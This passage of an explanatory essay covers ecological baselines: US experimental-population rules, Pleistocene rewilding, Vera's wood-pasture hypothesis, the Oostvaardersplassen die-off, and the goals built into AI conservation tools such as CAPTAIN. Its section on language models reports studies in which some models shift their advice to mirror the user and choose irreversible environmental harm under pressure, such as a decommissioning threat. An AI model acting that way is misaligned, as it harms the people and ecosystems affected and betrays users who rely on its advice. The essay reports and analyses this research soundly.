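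Keeping a species inside its historical range can be more dangerous than moving it outside. In 2019 biologists on Maui moved 14 kiwikiu, a critically endangered honeycreeper, to a recovering forest where the species had once lived. Mosquitoes had since reached the forest, and malaria killed most of the birds within weeks. Searchers later found only one still alive.

### The 2023 rule

The US Endangered Species Act lets the Fish and Wildlife Service release "experimental populations" of protected species under looser restrictions than usual, to make the releases more acceptable to local landowners. Until 2023, the Service's rules confined these releases to a species' probable historical range unless its main habitat had been irreversibly altered or destroyed.

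The Service dropped that restriction in July 2023, citing climate change and invasive species. It can now move a species before its old habitat is gone, but it must still find that the release will help conserve the species and consider possible harm to the receiving ecosystem. The 2023 rule was still in force in November 2025, when the government proposed changes to several other regulations under the Act but not to this one.

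Introduced brown tree snakes wiped out the wild population of the sihek, or Guam kingfisher, in the 1980s. The old exception already allowed conservationists to move the species elsewhere, because it had no safe habitat left to return to. In 2024 they released nine captive-bred birds on Palmyra Atoll, thousands of kilometres from Guam, and by the following spring some had laid eggs. The 2023 change matters more for species whose habitat is still deteriorating, because they can be moved while there are more animals left and more time to learn from a failure.

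The rule covers only some of the ways people move species. The Act puts few limits on what people do with privately grown plants, so volunteers were able to begin planting Florida torreya, an endangered conifer, in North Carolina in 2008 without waiting for a government programme.

### What "native" can mean

A US executive order of 1999 defined a native species as one that occurs, or historically occurred, in an ecosystem other than as a result of an introduction. Amaya and colleagues mention that Pacific bluefin tuna off California swam 1,000 km north during the great Pacific heatwave of 2013 to 2015. Under this definition, the tuna would be native in the waters they reached, but the marbled whites in northern England would not be native there, because people brought them. If other marbled whites later reached the next field unaided, they would count as native, even though a survey could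 not distinguish them from the introduced ones.

Franz Essl and colleagues proposed the word "neonative" in 2019 for species that spread on their own in response to changes people have caused. The term is useful because it distinguishes species by how they arrived without treating every arrival as an invader. It still leaves out species that people carried, including those that could not have crossed a motorway or a wheat field without help. Since people created those barriers, it seems odd to count either the lack of help or the help itself against a species.

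The definition also affects scores. Suppose a wood had 30 native plant species in 1990. Six have since died out because the summers are too hot, and six from further south have arrived on their own. The wood scores 80% against the 1990 list, which doesn't include the newcomers. If ecologists revise the list to fit the present climate, the wood scores 100%, and the score no longer shows the six losses. Scoville's rule, which requires a species to have been established for hundreds of years, would keep the score at 80% for centuries, even if the newcomers were the only plants that could replace the lost species.

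An ecologist could report that the wood has kept 24 of its 30 earlier species and gained six, how each of the six arrived, and whether it is harming the others. A manager deciding whether to pull up a seedling most needs to know whether its species is doing harm, which can't be determined from whether it is called "native".

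## Rewilding to prehistoric baselines and the Oostvaardersplassen

Some conservationists want to move species to replace animals that died out thousands of years ago. This is one form of rewilding, which means restoring natural processes, often by returning large animals or substitutes for them, with little management afterward. North America lost most of its large vertebrates about 13,000 years ago, near the end of the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages. In *Re-wilding North America* (2005), Donlan, Greene and colleagues proposed replacing them with living relatives. They published a longer version of the plan in 2006.

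### Cheetahs for the pronghorn

The pronghorn, a hoofed animal of the American grasslands, can easily outrun every predator it now meets. Donlan and his co-authors attribute its speed to the extinct American cheetah, and suggest that African cheetahs could hunt it instead. Elephants could stand in for mammoths and mastodons, which probably kept trees from taking over grassland.

They wanted to begin with the Bolson tortoise, a 50 kg reptile that survives only in a small part of northern Mexico, and with horses and camels, which both originated in North America. Small numbers of cheetahs, elephants and lions would live on private land. Eventually, fenced "ecological history parks" would cover large areas of the Great Plains where the human population is falling. The plan was also meant as insurance against the possible extinction of many of these animals in Africa and Asia.

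Donlan and his co-authors call the arrival of the first Americans a less arbitrary baseline than 1492, because people were probably at least partly responsible for the extinctions that followed. That is a reason to use human arrival as the baseline, but its date varies from place to place. People reached Europe more than 50,000 years ago and New Zealand only about 750 years ago. In North America, they arrived when the climate was colder and ice still covered much of Canada. A manager could therefore restore the lost animals' roles but not the conditions they lived in.

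Dustin Rubenstein and colleagues objected in 2006 that plants and animals had gone on evolving for 13,000 years without these species, so adding African ones might create a new ecosystem instead of restoring an old one. They also worried that the project could harm native species and take money from restoring animals lost more recently. Donlan's group had already conceded that disease, changed habitats and unexpected effects were serious problems, and wanted experiments before any release. In response to the complaint that the stand-ins are the wrong species, they cited the peregrine falcon, which conservationists restored in North America with captive birds from seven subspecies on four continents. The birds all bred equally well. But they belonged to a single species that had disappeared within living memory, so releasing African elephants in Nebraska would be much more speculative.

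Caro (2007) complained in *The Pleistocene Re-wilding Gambit* that opinions about baselines had "hijacked" the debate, and wanted to turn it towards questions that research could answer, such as what large animals do where people have already introduced them.

### Whether newcomers fill the old roles

*Introduced herbivores restore Late Pleistocene ecological functions* (Lundgren, Ramp and colleagues, 2020) compared plant-eating mammals from before the late Pleistocene extinctions with those alive today, using traits such as body size and diet. One measure was functional richness, the range of traits in a community. According to *After the mammoths*, a review of the extinctions' effects, introduced species restored 47% of the lost richness in South America and more than 100% in Australia.

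A figure above 100% is possible because the measure covers the spread of traits, not the particular animals. Suppose a region's herbivores once weighed between 20 and 1,000 kg, and extinction left only those up to 120 kg, shrinking the range by 880 kg. Introducing a 600 kg animal extends the range by 480 kg, or 55% of the loss. A 1,100 kg animal extends it by 980 kg, or 111%, even if nothing between 120 and 1,100 kg lives there. Real studies use several traits at once, but the same problem arises. *After the mammoths* reports that introduced animals in central Texas filled some of the lost trait space but produced a mixture unlike either the modern native fauna or the one before the extinctions.

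An animal's traits are also only a basis for predicting what it will do. Lundgren, Bergman and colleagues combined 3,995 measurements of plant abundance and diversity from 221 studies in *Functional traits—not nativeness—shape the effects of large mammalian herbivores on plant communities* (2024). They found no evidence that introduced herbivores affected plants differently from native ones. Body size and diet mattered more. This weakens the objection that a herbivore will do unusual damage to plants just because it is foreign, at least at the scale of a study plot. It doesn't show that a particular species would be harmless in a particular place. It also leaves out disease and conflict with people, and has little bearing on predators such as lions.

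### De-extinction

Some companies hope to avoid stand-ins by recreating the lost species. Scientists cloned a Pyrenean ibex in 2003, three years after the last one died, but the kid lived for only a few minutes. In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that disappeared around the same time as the mammoths. Its three animals were grey wolves with 20 edits to their DNA. By the company's comparison, grey wolves and dire wolves share about 99.5% of their DNA, which leaves roughly 12 million differences. IUCN's wolf specialists concluded that the animals were neither dire wolves nor suitable proxies for them.

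Colossal's planned mammoth would likewise be an Asian elephant edited to tolerate cold. It would not be a mammoth, but it could still help keep trees off grassland, which depends more on what the animal eats than on its genome. But it would have to live in herds, learn to find food in winter and breed for decades, and nobody has shown that it could. *De-extinction beyond species* applies the idea of extinction to ecological effects, such as trampling and grazing, and treats the return of large herbivores as a way to restore them. Cattle and horses can already produce many of these effects. In Europe, the argument for using them depends on what the continent looked like before farming.

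### Vera's half-open Europe

Most ecologists used to think that without people, closed forest would cover lowland Europe wherever trees can grow. Their evidence was that abandoned fields turn into forest and that most of the old pollen in lake mud comes from trees and hazel. *The Dynamic European Forest* (Vera, 2002) summarizes the Dutch ecologist Frans Vera's case against this view. Oak and hazel need light. In unmanaged forest reserves, old oaks survive but few young ones replace them, because beech, lime and other shade-tolerant trees crowd them out. Yet pollen shows that oak and hazel flourished alongside those trees for thousands of years, so Vera concludes that something must have let in light.

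Vera argues that wild cattle and horses allowed oak and hazel to regenerate in prehistoric landscapes. Both regenerate well in wood-pastures such as England's New Forest, where livestock graze among trees. Thorny shrubs such as blackthorn grow up in grassland and shield young oaks from grazing animals. The oaks grow into a grove and shade out the thorns. Animals then graze beneath the trees and eat the seedlings, so when the old trees die the grove turns back into grassland, where thorns can grow again. The landscape as a whole stays partly open while individual patches alternate between grassland and woodland.

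If Vera is right, a manager who fences out cattle to restore a natural forest moves the land further from its natural state. European targets for tree cover would also need to change.

### What the pollen can settle

Mitchell (2005), in *How Open Were European Primeval Forests?*, tested one step of the argument by comparing pollen from Ireland and the mainland. Prehistoric Ireland lacked the mainland's large grazers, so if oak and hazel needed such animals, their pollen should be much scarcer there. The proportions were similar. Mitchell also examined pollen from small hollows, which mainly record nearby trees, and concluded that only people had ever kept forests open. In his view, large herbivores influenced which trees grew but did not stop the canopy from closing. Birks (2005), in *Mind the gap*, agreed that the results supported rejecting Vera's hypothesis.

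The Irish comparison is strong evidence that oak and hazel can persist without cattle, but it doesn't show that the mainland, which did have cattle, had closed forest. The comparison also concerns the period after the last ice age, when hunters had already thinned out Europe's large animals and the elephants and rhinoceroses had gone.

Pearce, Mazier and colleagues (2023), in *Substantial light woodland and open vegetation characterized the temperate forest biome*, went back to the last interglacial, a warm period 129,000 to 116,000 years ago. The climate was similar to today's, and modern humans had not yet spread into Europe. They used 96 pollen records and a model called REVEALS, which corrects for the fact that some plants release more pollen than others and that some pollen travels further. In simplified form, if nᵢ is the number of pollen grains from plant i and aᵢ is the amount of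 its pollen that reaches the site per unit of cover, then

Share of plant i = (nᵢ / aᵢ) / Σ (nⱼ / aⱼ)

Suppose a pollen sample has 900 tree grains and 100 grass grains, and trees deliver six times as much pollen as grass from the same area. Dividing the tree count by six corrects the amounts to 150 for trees and 100 for grass, so grass covered 40% of the land although it supplied 10% of the pollen.

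Pearce and colleagues estimated the following averages for Europe's temperate forest zone. The early phase is when oak and hazel were most abundant, and the late phase is when hornbeam was.

| Vegetation | Early phase | Late phase |
|---|---|---|
| Open (grasses, herbs, heath) | 19% | 16% |
| Light woodland (such as hazel, oak, birch) | 60% | 34% |
| Closed forest (such as hornbeam, beech, lime) | 21% | 49% |

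Open land and light woodland together made up 79% and then 51% (the late figures do not add up exactly because of rounding). This is strong evidence against unbroken forest. How far it supports Vera depends on the middle row, which groups plants by how much light they usually need and does not measure gaps in the canopy. Pearce and colleagues note that hazel can thrive under lightly shading trees such as oak, so a fairly dense oak wood with hazel beneath it would count entirely as light woodland. On the strictest reading, less than a fifth of the land was open, and about half of the map squares had no more than 10% open vegetation.

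The squares are also large, one degree of latitude by one of longitude. A square with 20% grass might contain scattered trees throughout, as in a wood-pasture, or a dense forest beside a large meadow.

The cause of this openness is even less certain. Climate and terrain explained only about 22.5% of the variation in openness within the temperate zone. Pearce and colleagues think large herbivores could plausibly explain much of the rest, but they had no measure of herbivore numbers to test this and could not reconstruct the soils. *Beyond the closed forest paradigm* (2025), a follow-up, also favours herbivores and finds limited evidence of frequent fire.

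Nikulina, Zapolska and colleagues (2025) reached a different answer in *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe*, although Pearce and some of her co-authors took part. They started with the vegetation that the climate would support, then simulated grazing, lightning fires, hunting and burning by people, and searched for settings that reproduced the pollen results. Climate, herbivores and natural fires could not reproduce them without fires set by people, who in the last interglacial were Neanderthals.

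That would undermine the reason for choosing this period. Pearce and colleagues treat it as nearly free of human influence because Neanderthals were few, but Nikulina and colleagues say there are no solid data on how many there were. At Neumark-Nord in Germany, *Landscape modification by Last Interglacial Neanderthals* describes unusually open vegetation within about a kilometre of a lake basin where Neanderthals lived. One site can't show what happened across a continent. The simulation is weak evidence too, because if it understates how many trees elephants destroyed, it will overstate the effect of human fires.

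The wider evidence increasingly favours a mixed landscape. Czyżewski, Søndergaard and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Europe's temperate forests*, reviewed pollen, fossil teeth, charcoal and ancient DNA from the past 23 million years and concluded that a mosaic of woodland and grassland prevailed, probably in large part because of wild herbivores. Tree cover expanded after most of the largest animals died out. Mitchell could therefore be largely right about the forests of 8,000 years ago, and Vera about those of 120,000 years ago. Managers would still have to choose which period's landscape to treat as natural.

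### A reserve on the seabed

Vera helped put his ideas into practice long before most of this evidence existed. The Oostvaardersplassen is a reserve of about 56 square kilometres near Amsterdam, on land that lay under water until Dutch engineers drained it in 1968. The government had intended part of the area for industry. While it lay unused, a marsh developed, and thousands of greylag geese came to moult there. The geese ate the reeds and kept the marsh from growing over, which suggested to Vera that wild grazers could shape a landscape without human help.

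The geese also needed grassland nearby. To maintain it, managers introduced Heck cattle in 1983, Konik horses in 1984 and red deer in 1992, no more than a few dozen of each. German zoo directors had bred Heck cattle to resemble the aurochs, the extinct wild ancestor of cattle, and Koniks are hardy Polish ponies that resemble Europe's extinct wild horses. The animals lived inside a fence with no predators large enough to hunt them. Staatsbosbeheer, the state forestry agency that runs the reserve, mostly let the food supply limit their numbers.

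The herds grew into the thousands. At first the reserve was a success for birds. Spoonbills and great white egrets bred in the marsh, and in 2006 white-tailed eagles nested there, the first to do so in the Netherlands in modern times. But the grazers ate or stripped the willows and elders on the drier land, much of which became short grass. That suited geese, but birds of scrub and tall vegetation declined.

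The reserve did not develop the mosaic Vera had described. In his 2017 doctoral thesis on the reserve, the ecologist Perry Cornelissen found that shrubs and trees could not establish themselves among so many grazers. He suggested that new woodland needed periods when herbivore numbers were low. Vera's cycle needs something similar, since thorny shrubs must establish themselves before they can protect young oaks. In an unfenced landscape, disease, predators or migration might reduce grazing enough for this to happen. The Oostvaardersplassen is therefore good evidence that many fenced grazers on rich soil can suppress trees, but it is a poor test of how aurochs affected vegetation across Europe.

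### The winter of 2017–18

Animals had starved in earlier winters, and the government twice asked an international committee for advice. In 2006 and 2010, the committee accepted that the herds could remain largely wild but wanted rangers to shoot animals that were unlikely to survive, to spare them a slow death. In 2010 it also called for more shelter and for shooting weak animals earlier.

Several mild winters then let the herds grow further. In autumn 2017 there were 5,230 cattle, horses and deer, about 2.6 per hectare on the reserve's roughly 2,000 hectares of grazing land. By the following spring 1,850 were left, a fall of 65%. The Guardian reported in April 2018 that rangers had shot about 90% of the animals that died. Protesters threw hay over the fence, and some threatened staff. The province of Flevoland, by then responsible for policy on the reserve, ordered emergency feeding.

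The province had also asked a committee led by the former politician Pieter van Geel for a new plan. In April 2018 the committee recommended a limit of 1,500 large grazers, along with more woodland, shelter and marsh. The provincial parliament adopted the plan that July. The following winter Staatsbosbeheer set out to shoot 1,830 red deer, which would leave 490. Animal-protection groups that had objected to the starvation also objected to the cull, and a judge refused to halt it while their challenge was pending. From 2020 managers lowered the water level in part of the marsh so that reeds could grow back.

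### Whose failure it was

Vera and the reserve's managers had a better defence than one would guess from the photographs of dead horses. Many wild herbivores die in hard winters or dry seasons, and food often limits the numbers of large species more than predators do. Unlike most Dutch livestock, the animals at the Oostvaardersplassen lived in natural herds, chose their own mates and were free to roam. Rangers shot most of the animals that were going to die anyway. A population crash might even have helped the vegetation by giving shrubs a few years to grow.

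Capping the herd reduces deaths mainly because fewer animals are born, and rangers now have to kill healthy ones. If a herd produces young equal to a fifth of its number each year, a stable herd of 5,000 loses 1,000 animals a year and one of 1,500 loses 300. People who care most about suffering will probably prefer the cap, but those who think a mostly free life is worth a hard last month may not.

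The fence is the weakest point in the comparison with wild herds, because many wild animals can leave when food runs short. The government had planned a corridor, the Oostvaarderswold, to connect the reserve to other woods and eventually to the Veluwe, a large area of forest and heath. A new government withdrew the money in 2010, and the project collapsed. Vera's supporters can fairly say that nobody completed the experiment, but the managers knew the animals couldn't leave and let the herds keep growing.

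The fence also affects who is responsible for the animals. A farmer who let cattle starve in a field would be breaking the law. An animal-protection society took the Dutch state to court in the 2000s and lost, because the judges did not regard these animals as kept livestock. But people had bred the cattle, put them there and fenced them in, which seems enough to create a moral duty to prevent avoidable starvation, however wild the animals had become.

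People also disagreed about the baseline. The site had been seabed, so it had no earlier land ecosystem to restore. Vera took a prehistoric river delta as the model, European law set targets for birds that had arrived only after the drainage, and many local people wanted a green landscape with healthy animals. These goals were compatible while the herds were small. Pollen evidence could not have established which goal should take priority. The provincial parliament eventually decided, largely in response to public anger. Its decision had a democratic basis that the earlier policy had partly lacked, but the limit of 1,500 animals was based more on public tolerance than on knowledge of aurochs.

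### Aiming at processes

Many supporters of rewilding now avoid naming a past landscape as the goal. Andrea Perino and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that rewilding should restore three processes and let the ecosystem develop from there. These are trophic complexity (the variety of feeding relationships among plants, herbivores, predators and scavengers), random disturbance (such as floods, fires and storms), and dispersal (the movement of plants and animals between places). Managers assess which of these processes people have weakened, then remove a dam, for example, or return a missing predator.

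On this approach, the Oostvaardersplassen looks more like incomplete rewilding than failed rewilding. The reserve had plenty of grazing but no large predators, and its grazers had almost no way to disperse. Feeding the animals would have relieved their hunger without restoring dispersal, which a corridor would have done. Identifying these missing processes is more useful than asking whether the reserve resembled an ancient delta.

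It also suits a changing climate, because nobody has to specify which trees should grow in 2080. Managers can act without knowing the exact target. If a river has lost nearly all its floods, they can be fairly confident that it needs more, even if they don't know whether it naturally flooded every two years or every three.

More dispersal or trophic complexity is not always an improvement. Dams that block native fish can also keep out invaders, and smallmouth bass reached the Grand Canyon by passing through Glen Canyon Dam. Managers who open a barrier therefore need a way to tell good dispersal from bad. Similarly, saying that the Oostvaardersplassen lacks wolves assumes a list of animals that belong there. The list depends on the period chosen, since Europe had wolves but no elephants in 1500 and had both during the last interglacial. A manager can sensibly reject elephants as impractical,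 but that decision does not follow from a list of ecological processes.

Lean's *Open Border Ecosystems* describes versions of rewilding that drop the comparison with history and aim only for an ecosystem that runs itself. It mainly argues against a more extreme view, that people should let species move freely around the world because the resulting mixtures will be more productive. Defenders of this view often point out that introduced species can increase the number of species in a place. Suppose two islands each have 10 species found nowhere else. After trade begins, three on each island die out and five of the survivors from each colonize the other. Both islands now have 12 species, but the world has 14 instead of 20. Even so, each island could have working food webs, storms and plenty of dispersal.

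Lean thinks this is a reason to protect species where they are native, and argues that strong evidence of harm from invasive species also undermines the economic case. Perino and colleagues aren't committed to the view he attacks, since they want to rebuild food webs, not just leave them alone. Still, if their three processes were the only target, a manager would have no reason to mind the six extinctions as long as other species took over the same roles. To count the extinctions as a loss, the manager has to compare the species on the islands now with those that lived there before.

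Process-based rewilding can proceed without a detailed description of the end state, which is an advantage where the past is poorly known or cannot be restored. It still needs a reference to identify which processes are missing, and limits on the losses those processes may cause. At the Oostvaardersplassen, nobody had secured public agreement on those limits before the herds grew. A reserve that plans to leave its animals alone could set such limits in advance, for example by stating how many animals may die in a winter before rangers intervene, which birds the reserve must not lose, and who may change these rules.

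## The ecological goals inside today's AI systems

Planning software needs a numerical goal before it starts, whereas the managers of the Oostvaardersplassen could let the herds grow for decades before anyone set a limit. *Improving biodiversity protection through artificial intelligence* (Silvestro, Goria and colleagues, 2022) introduced CAPTAIN (Conservation Area Prioritization Through Artificial Intelligence), a program that chooses land to protect. It uses reinforcement learning, trying many actions and gradually favouring those that earn a higher reward.

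### How CAPTAIN learns

CAPTAIN trains in a simulated landscape, a grid of cells where individuals of many species reproduce, spread and die while human disturbance increases and the climate changes. At each step the program gets a summary of every block of 5 by 5 cells, including how many of the block's species are not yet in any reserve, how many are rare, and how much of the remaining budget the block would cost. A small neural network turns these summaries into a probability of protecting each block. Protection cuts human disturbance in the block to a low level but does nothing about the climate.

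The reward is usually the number of species that survive to the end of the simulation. Training runs many copies of the simulation at once, each with slightly different network settings, then shifts the settings towards those that received a higher reward than the recent average. Silvestro (2024), in *We built an AI tool to help set priorities for conservation*, compares this to playing a video game many times.

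In 250 simulations, CAPTAIN saved an average of 26% more species than choosing blocks at random when it had a complete survey at every step. The figure was 24.9% when it instead had error-prone species lists at every step, like those volunteers collect, and 20% when it had one perfect survey at the start. Rough but regular monitoring therefore seems more useful than a single perfect survey, at least in a simulated world that keeps changing.

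Silvestro and colleagues also compared CAPTAIN with Marxan, the most widely used planning software. When both had to choose all their reserves at once, CAPTAIN did better in 64% of simulations and reduced species losses by an average of 9.2%. Part of this advantage may come from the task, which was to minimize losses within a fixed budget. CAPTAIN's developers built it to do this, whereas Marxan normally looks for the cheapest way to meet a target.

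They then used real data from Madagascar, covering 1,517 tree species that grow nowhere else and 22,394 squares of 5 by 5 km. The target was to protect at least 10% of every species' range using at most 10% of the squares. CAPTAIN met it in 68% of its runs and Marxan in no more than 2%. But the range maps came from models of where each tree could live, and nobody has observed whether more trees survive under CAPTAIN's plan. Species included in a reserve can also still die out. In one of the simulations, the reserves included 447 species, but climate change meant that only 421 survived.

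### The baseline in the reward

CAPTAIN has no setting called a baseline, but its users choose one when they supply a species list, a start date and a metric.

The species list determines what can count as a loss. The Madagascar data contained only trees, so a plan could leave out the best places for the island's frogs without losing any reward.

The start date determines which losses count. CAPTAIN's reward depends on the species present when the simulation begins, so earlier extinctions do not reduce it. *Integrating Open-Source Data and Advanced Machine Learning for Forest Conservation Prioritisation* (Horn, Silvestro and colleagues, 2026) applies the program to German forests using species records from 2016 to 2024. A plant that died out in Germany in 1950 would not be in those records, and a plan could score perfectly without it. The restoration objectives for the Dogger Bank also left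 out earlier losses.

The metric determines which of the remaining species or places matter most. Silvestro and colleagues trained CAPTAIN with three different rewards and compared the results with random choice.

| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Number of species that survive | 26% more species saved |
| Commercial value of the species that survive | 10.9% fewer species lost |
| Area protected | 27.6% more area protected, but 13.6% more species lost |

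In CAPTAIN, the program that maximized protected area bought the cheapest land. Land in the model costs less where there is less human disturbance, so cheap land is often the land that needs protection least. The program lost more species than chance would, but the difference varied so much between simulations that it was not statistically significant. It is safer to conclude that maximizing area was no better than chance at saving species. That is still a concern for governments that have promised to protect 30% of their land and sea by 2030.

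Even the first reward covers only a small part of ecological integrity. It gives the same value to a species with ten survivors as to one with ten million, and it leaves out processes such as flooding unless they affect survival. In the simulation, human disturbance changes death rates and limits how many individuals a place can support, and protection always reduces that disturbance. If somebody entered the Makah's fires at Ozette as disturbance, CAPTAIN would stop the burning to protect the prairie. The developers could model fire differently, but they would first have to know that the prairie may depend on it.

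*Using artificial intelligence to optimize ecological restoration for climate and biodiversity*, a later paper on CAPTAIN, notes that restoration priorities depend on whether the main aim is to store carbon or to protect threatened species. Sustainability in the Digital Age, a research group, describes a different AI system, which explicitly includes ecological integrity among the four measures it uses to find places in Canada where conservation would help most. Such a system needs data on integrity, but global maps of integrity disagree widely, and choosing a map also means choosing a baseline.

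### Adding local people's preferences

A plan that saves the most species may also close a village's hunting ground. In 2026 CAPTAIN's developers proposed a redesign to deal with such conflicts, which Silvestro, Goria and colleagues describe in *Reconciling top-down and bottom-up conservation priorities with reinforcement learning from human feedback*. CAPTAIN would first draw up a plan from biological and economic data. Local people would comment on it, the program would revise it, and the two steps would repeat until the plan was acceptable. In simplified form, the new reward is

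R = R_bio + α × R_human

R_bio is the old reward, R_human is a score for how well the plan suits local people, and α is a weight of zero or more. People could choose between pairs of plans, mark places such as sacred sites on a map, or answer in their own words, which a language model would convert into numbers. For the pairs, the program would use a standard formula in which the chance that someone prefers plan 1 to plan 2 is

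e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the plans' scores. If 75% of people prefer plan 1, its score is higher by about 1.1.

The weight α can determine which plan is chosen. Suppose one plan saves 100 species and scores 2 with local people, and another saves 90 and scores 6. The first plan wins if α is below 2.5, and the second if it is above. The right value of α can't be determined from biology. Silvestro and colleagues sensibly suggest trying several values to show people the trade-off, but somebody still has to choose one.

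Local people also disagree among themselves. If the program learns from whoever responds most, the loudest or best-connected people will shape the plan. Averaging the groups' scores avoids that but can sacrifice a minority's interests, as in this invented case with scores out of 10.

| Plan | Fishers | Hunters | Farmers | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

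Plan A has the higher average but gives the farmers nothing. Planners could give the farmers' score double weight, which would lower plan A's average to 4.5 and make plan B the winner. But Silvestro and colleagues think weights are not enough, because an average still reduces conflicting wishes to one number and may produce a compromise that satisfies no group. They propose choosing the plan whose worst-served group fares best, which here is plan B.

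This rule protects minorities better than it prevents bad compromises. If plan B scored only 1 with every group, the rule would still choose it over plan A, although nobody would be satisfied and two of the groups would lose 8 points each. Silvestro and colleagues accept that no plan can please everyone when groups disagree deeply, and they want the program to then offer several plans for people to discuss. The result also depends on who lists the groups. If the list puts tenant farmers in the same group as their landlords, a plan that ruins the tenants may still score well.

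Silvestro and colleagues propose the redesign but report no results from real communities. They suggest first testing the software on language models that play local officials and residents, to see how much feedback it takes to change a plan and what happens when the feedback is contradictory. They rule out using these simulated residents in place of real ones, partly because language models have learned little from Indigenous sources.

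### What language models recommend

Language models such as ChatGPT also give ecological advice, but their developers don't usually set them a target such as the number of species saved, so researchers have to infer their leanings from their answers. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) gave 31 models questions from a German survey of 2,552 people. The survey scores people from 0 to 10 on how they feel and how they think about environmental problems. On both scales, 19 models scored above the German average and four scored below it. Most of the differences were modest, and 22 models were within the range that covers about two-thirds of Germans.

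The answers also changed with the user. Kunkel and colleagues told three of the models that the user was, for example, a CFO or worked for an environmental group. Across both scales, the answers moved by an average of 0.7 points for GPT-5.2, 1.6 for Grok 4.1 and 1.9 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kunkel and colleagues see this as a tendency to mirror the user's views. Three models are too few to show how common it is. The survey did not cover questions about baselines, but if the same thing happens with them, a sugarcane grower and a conservationist could get different advice about restoring the same riverbank.

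Opinions in a survey are also weak evidence of what a model will do when it has a job to finish. In *Beyond the greenwash*, Northen and Wang (2026) gave models operational decisions with at least one option that was good for people and nature and one that did irreversible harm for a short-term gain. They repeated each decision at six levels of pressure: neutral instructions, a performance target, a single metric as the only goal, a threat to decommission the model, an instruction to ignore side effects, and a final level with the most pressure.

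One open model from the Qwen family never chose irreversible harm in the 22 relevant scenarios at the two lowest levels. It chose such harm in three under the threat of decommissioning, 14 when told to ignore side effects and 17 at the highest level. Northen and Wang then trained versions of it on documents about outcomes that benefit people, nature and AI together. At the highest level, the version with the least training chose irreversible harm once and the version with the most training chose it seven times. Northen and Wang don't know why more training made the model less reliable.

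Northen and Wang also tested 21 models available online and scored each by roughly its average share of harmful choices across the six levels. Scores ranged from 0 for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 to 0.927. Northen and Wang conclude that most of the models express high concern for nature but give way under pressure. Their results don't fully support this, because they got usable ratings of stated concern from only 11 models, and in six of those the ratings didn't match the models' choices.

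The exact scores are also fragile. The test ran each model once on each scenario at each level, and changing only the version of a software library lowered the original Qwen model's score from 0.250 to 0.196. Claude models also helped write the scenarios, which Northen and Wang acknowledge could have favoured the Claude family. The test is still useful evidence that a model's answers to easy questions don't predict its choices under pressure. But every scenario had a clearly better option, so the results don't show how a model would choose between burning the prairie at Ozette and letting the forest grow.

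In an older audit of restoration advice, published in 2024, Danilo Urzedo and colleagues asked ChatGPT 30 questions 1,000 times each. According to *Study finds that AI chatbots neglect diverse sources of conservation expertise*, an account from CSIRO, the Australian research agency where they worked, trees made up almost 92% of the plant types in the answers. Grasslands, savannas and drylands hardly appeared. Only 2% of the experience described came from Indigenous and community restoration. Someone who followed this advice might plant a forest on an open prairie without realizing that they had chosen forest as the baseline.

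OpenAI has since replaced the models Urzedo's team tested, so those percentages are out of date. Later research has focused more on accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) tested five models on 21,955 species and found that their performance differed between retrieving information and ecological reasoning. It also cites an earlier test in which Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o had trouble mapping species' ranges and classifying threats. Imperial College London's *AI Assistants to Transform Conservation* reports that reliable answers depend heavily on how a system retrieves its evidence, and warns against relying on a general chatbot alone. That study used multiple-choice questions, which are easier to mark than advice on what a damaged wetland should become.

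### When a measure becomes a target

CAPTAIN's purchases of cheap land illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. In *Goodhart's Law*, Parker, Parsons and Azevedo quote Strathern's 1997 version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The amount of protected land may be a fair sign of how well a country looks after its wildlife when nobody is trying to maximize that amount. Once officials have to increase it, they can look for land that adds area without protecting much wildlife.

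In 2011 Newton applied Goodhart's law to biodiversity in *Implications of Goodhart's Law for monitoring global biodiversity loss*. Klain and Chan (2011), in *Review in Faculty of 1000*, summarize his warning that people tend to manipulate any measure used as an official indicator.

An indicator can mislead even if nobody falsifies anything. The Red List Index tracks the average extinction risk of groups of species. As Butchart explains in *Measuring trends in extinction risk*, it changes when species genuinely improve or deteriorate enough to move between categories of threat. Suppose the boundaries between three categories are at 250 and 1,000 adults. Increasing one frog species from 240 adults to 260 would improve the index, but increasing another from 260 to 900 would not. An agency trying to improve the index would therefore fund work on the first species, gaining 20 adults instead of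 640.

Protected areas are the best documented case of people meeting a habitat measure without achieving much of its purpose. Silvestro and colleagues cite research on "residual" reserves in Brazil and at sea, which governments place where there is little to log, mine or fish. Such reserves count fully towards an area target and cause few conflicts, but they often protect places that were in little danger. Officials can choose such places without intending to cheat, since cheap and uncontroversial land is easier to protect.

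England's habitat metric gives developers a more direct reason to influence the score. New developments generally have to leave biodiversity 10% higher than before and maintain the gain for at least 30 years. University of Oxford's *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Policy Overview* explains that the metric combines a habitat's area, its distinctiveness and its condition. In simplified form,

Units = area × distinctiveness × condition

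Two hectares of grassland with a distinctiveness of 4 are worth 16 units if an ecologist rates their condition as moderate (2) and 8 units if the rating is poor (1). The developer then has to provide 17.6 or 8.8 units, respectively. A developer could also lower the rating by damaging the grassland before the survey, but if someone degraded the land without permission after 30 January 2020, officials use its value before the damage.

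The date doesn't help when ecologists rate the same field differently. Carbon Pulse's *Ecologists’ habitat condition judgements really matter for UK biodiversity net gain* (2026) reports that ordinary differences in professional judgement can greatly change what a developer owes. This shows inconsistency rather than gaming, but a developer who could choose among several honest ecologists would have a reason to hire the one who gave low ratings. *Condition Assessment Variability in England’s Biodiversity Net Gain* (Salamanca Leon, Hallman and colleagues, 2026) recommends detailed guidance, better training and rigorous testing before any such metric becomes compulsory. Checking the ratings also takes staff, and IES's *BNG in practice* (2025) found many local planning authorities struggling with the work a year after the rules took effect.

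Independent checks and secrecy are two defences against Goodhart's law. Northen and Wang keep their scenarios private so that AI developers can't train models to pass them, but this makes it harder for other researchers to judge whether the scenarios are fair. A planning authority could publish its metric and send its own ecologists to a random sample of sites, without telling property developers which ones. The property developers would know the rules but couldn't count on a favourable rating going unchecked.

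## How an AI could fix one baseline in place

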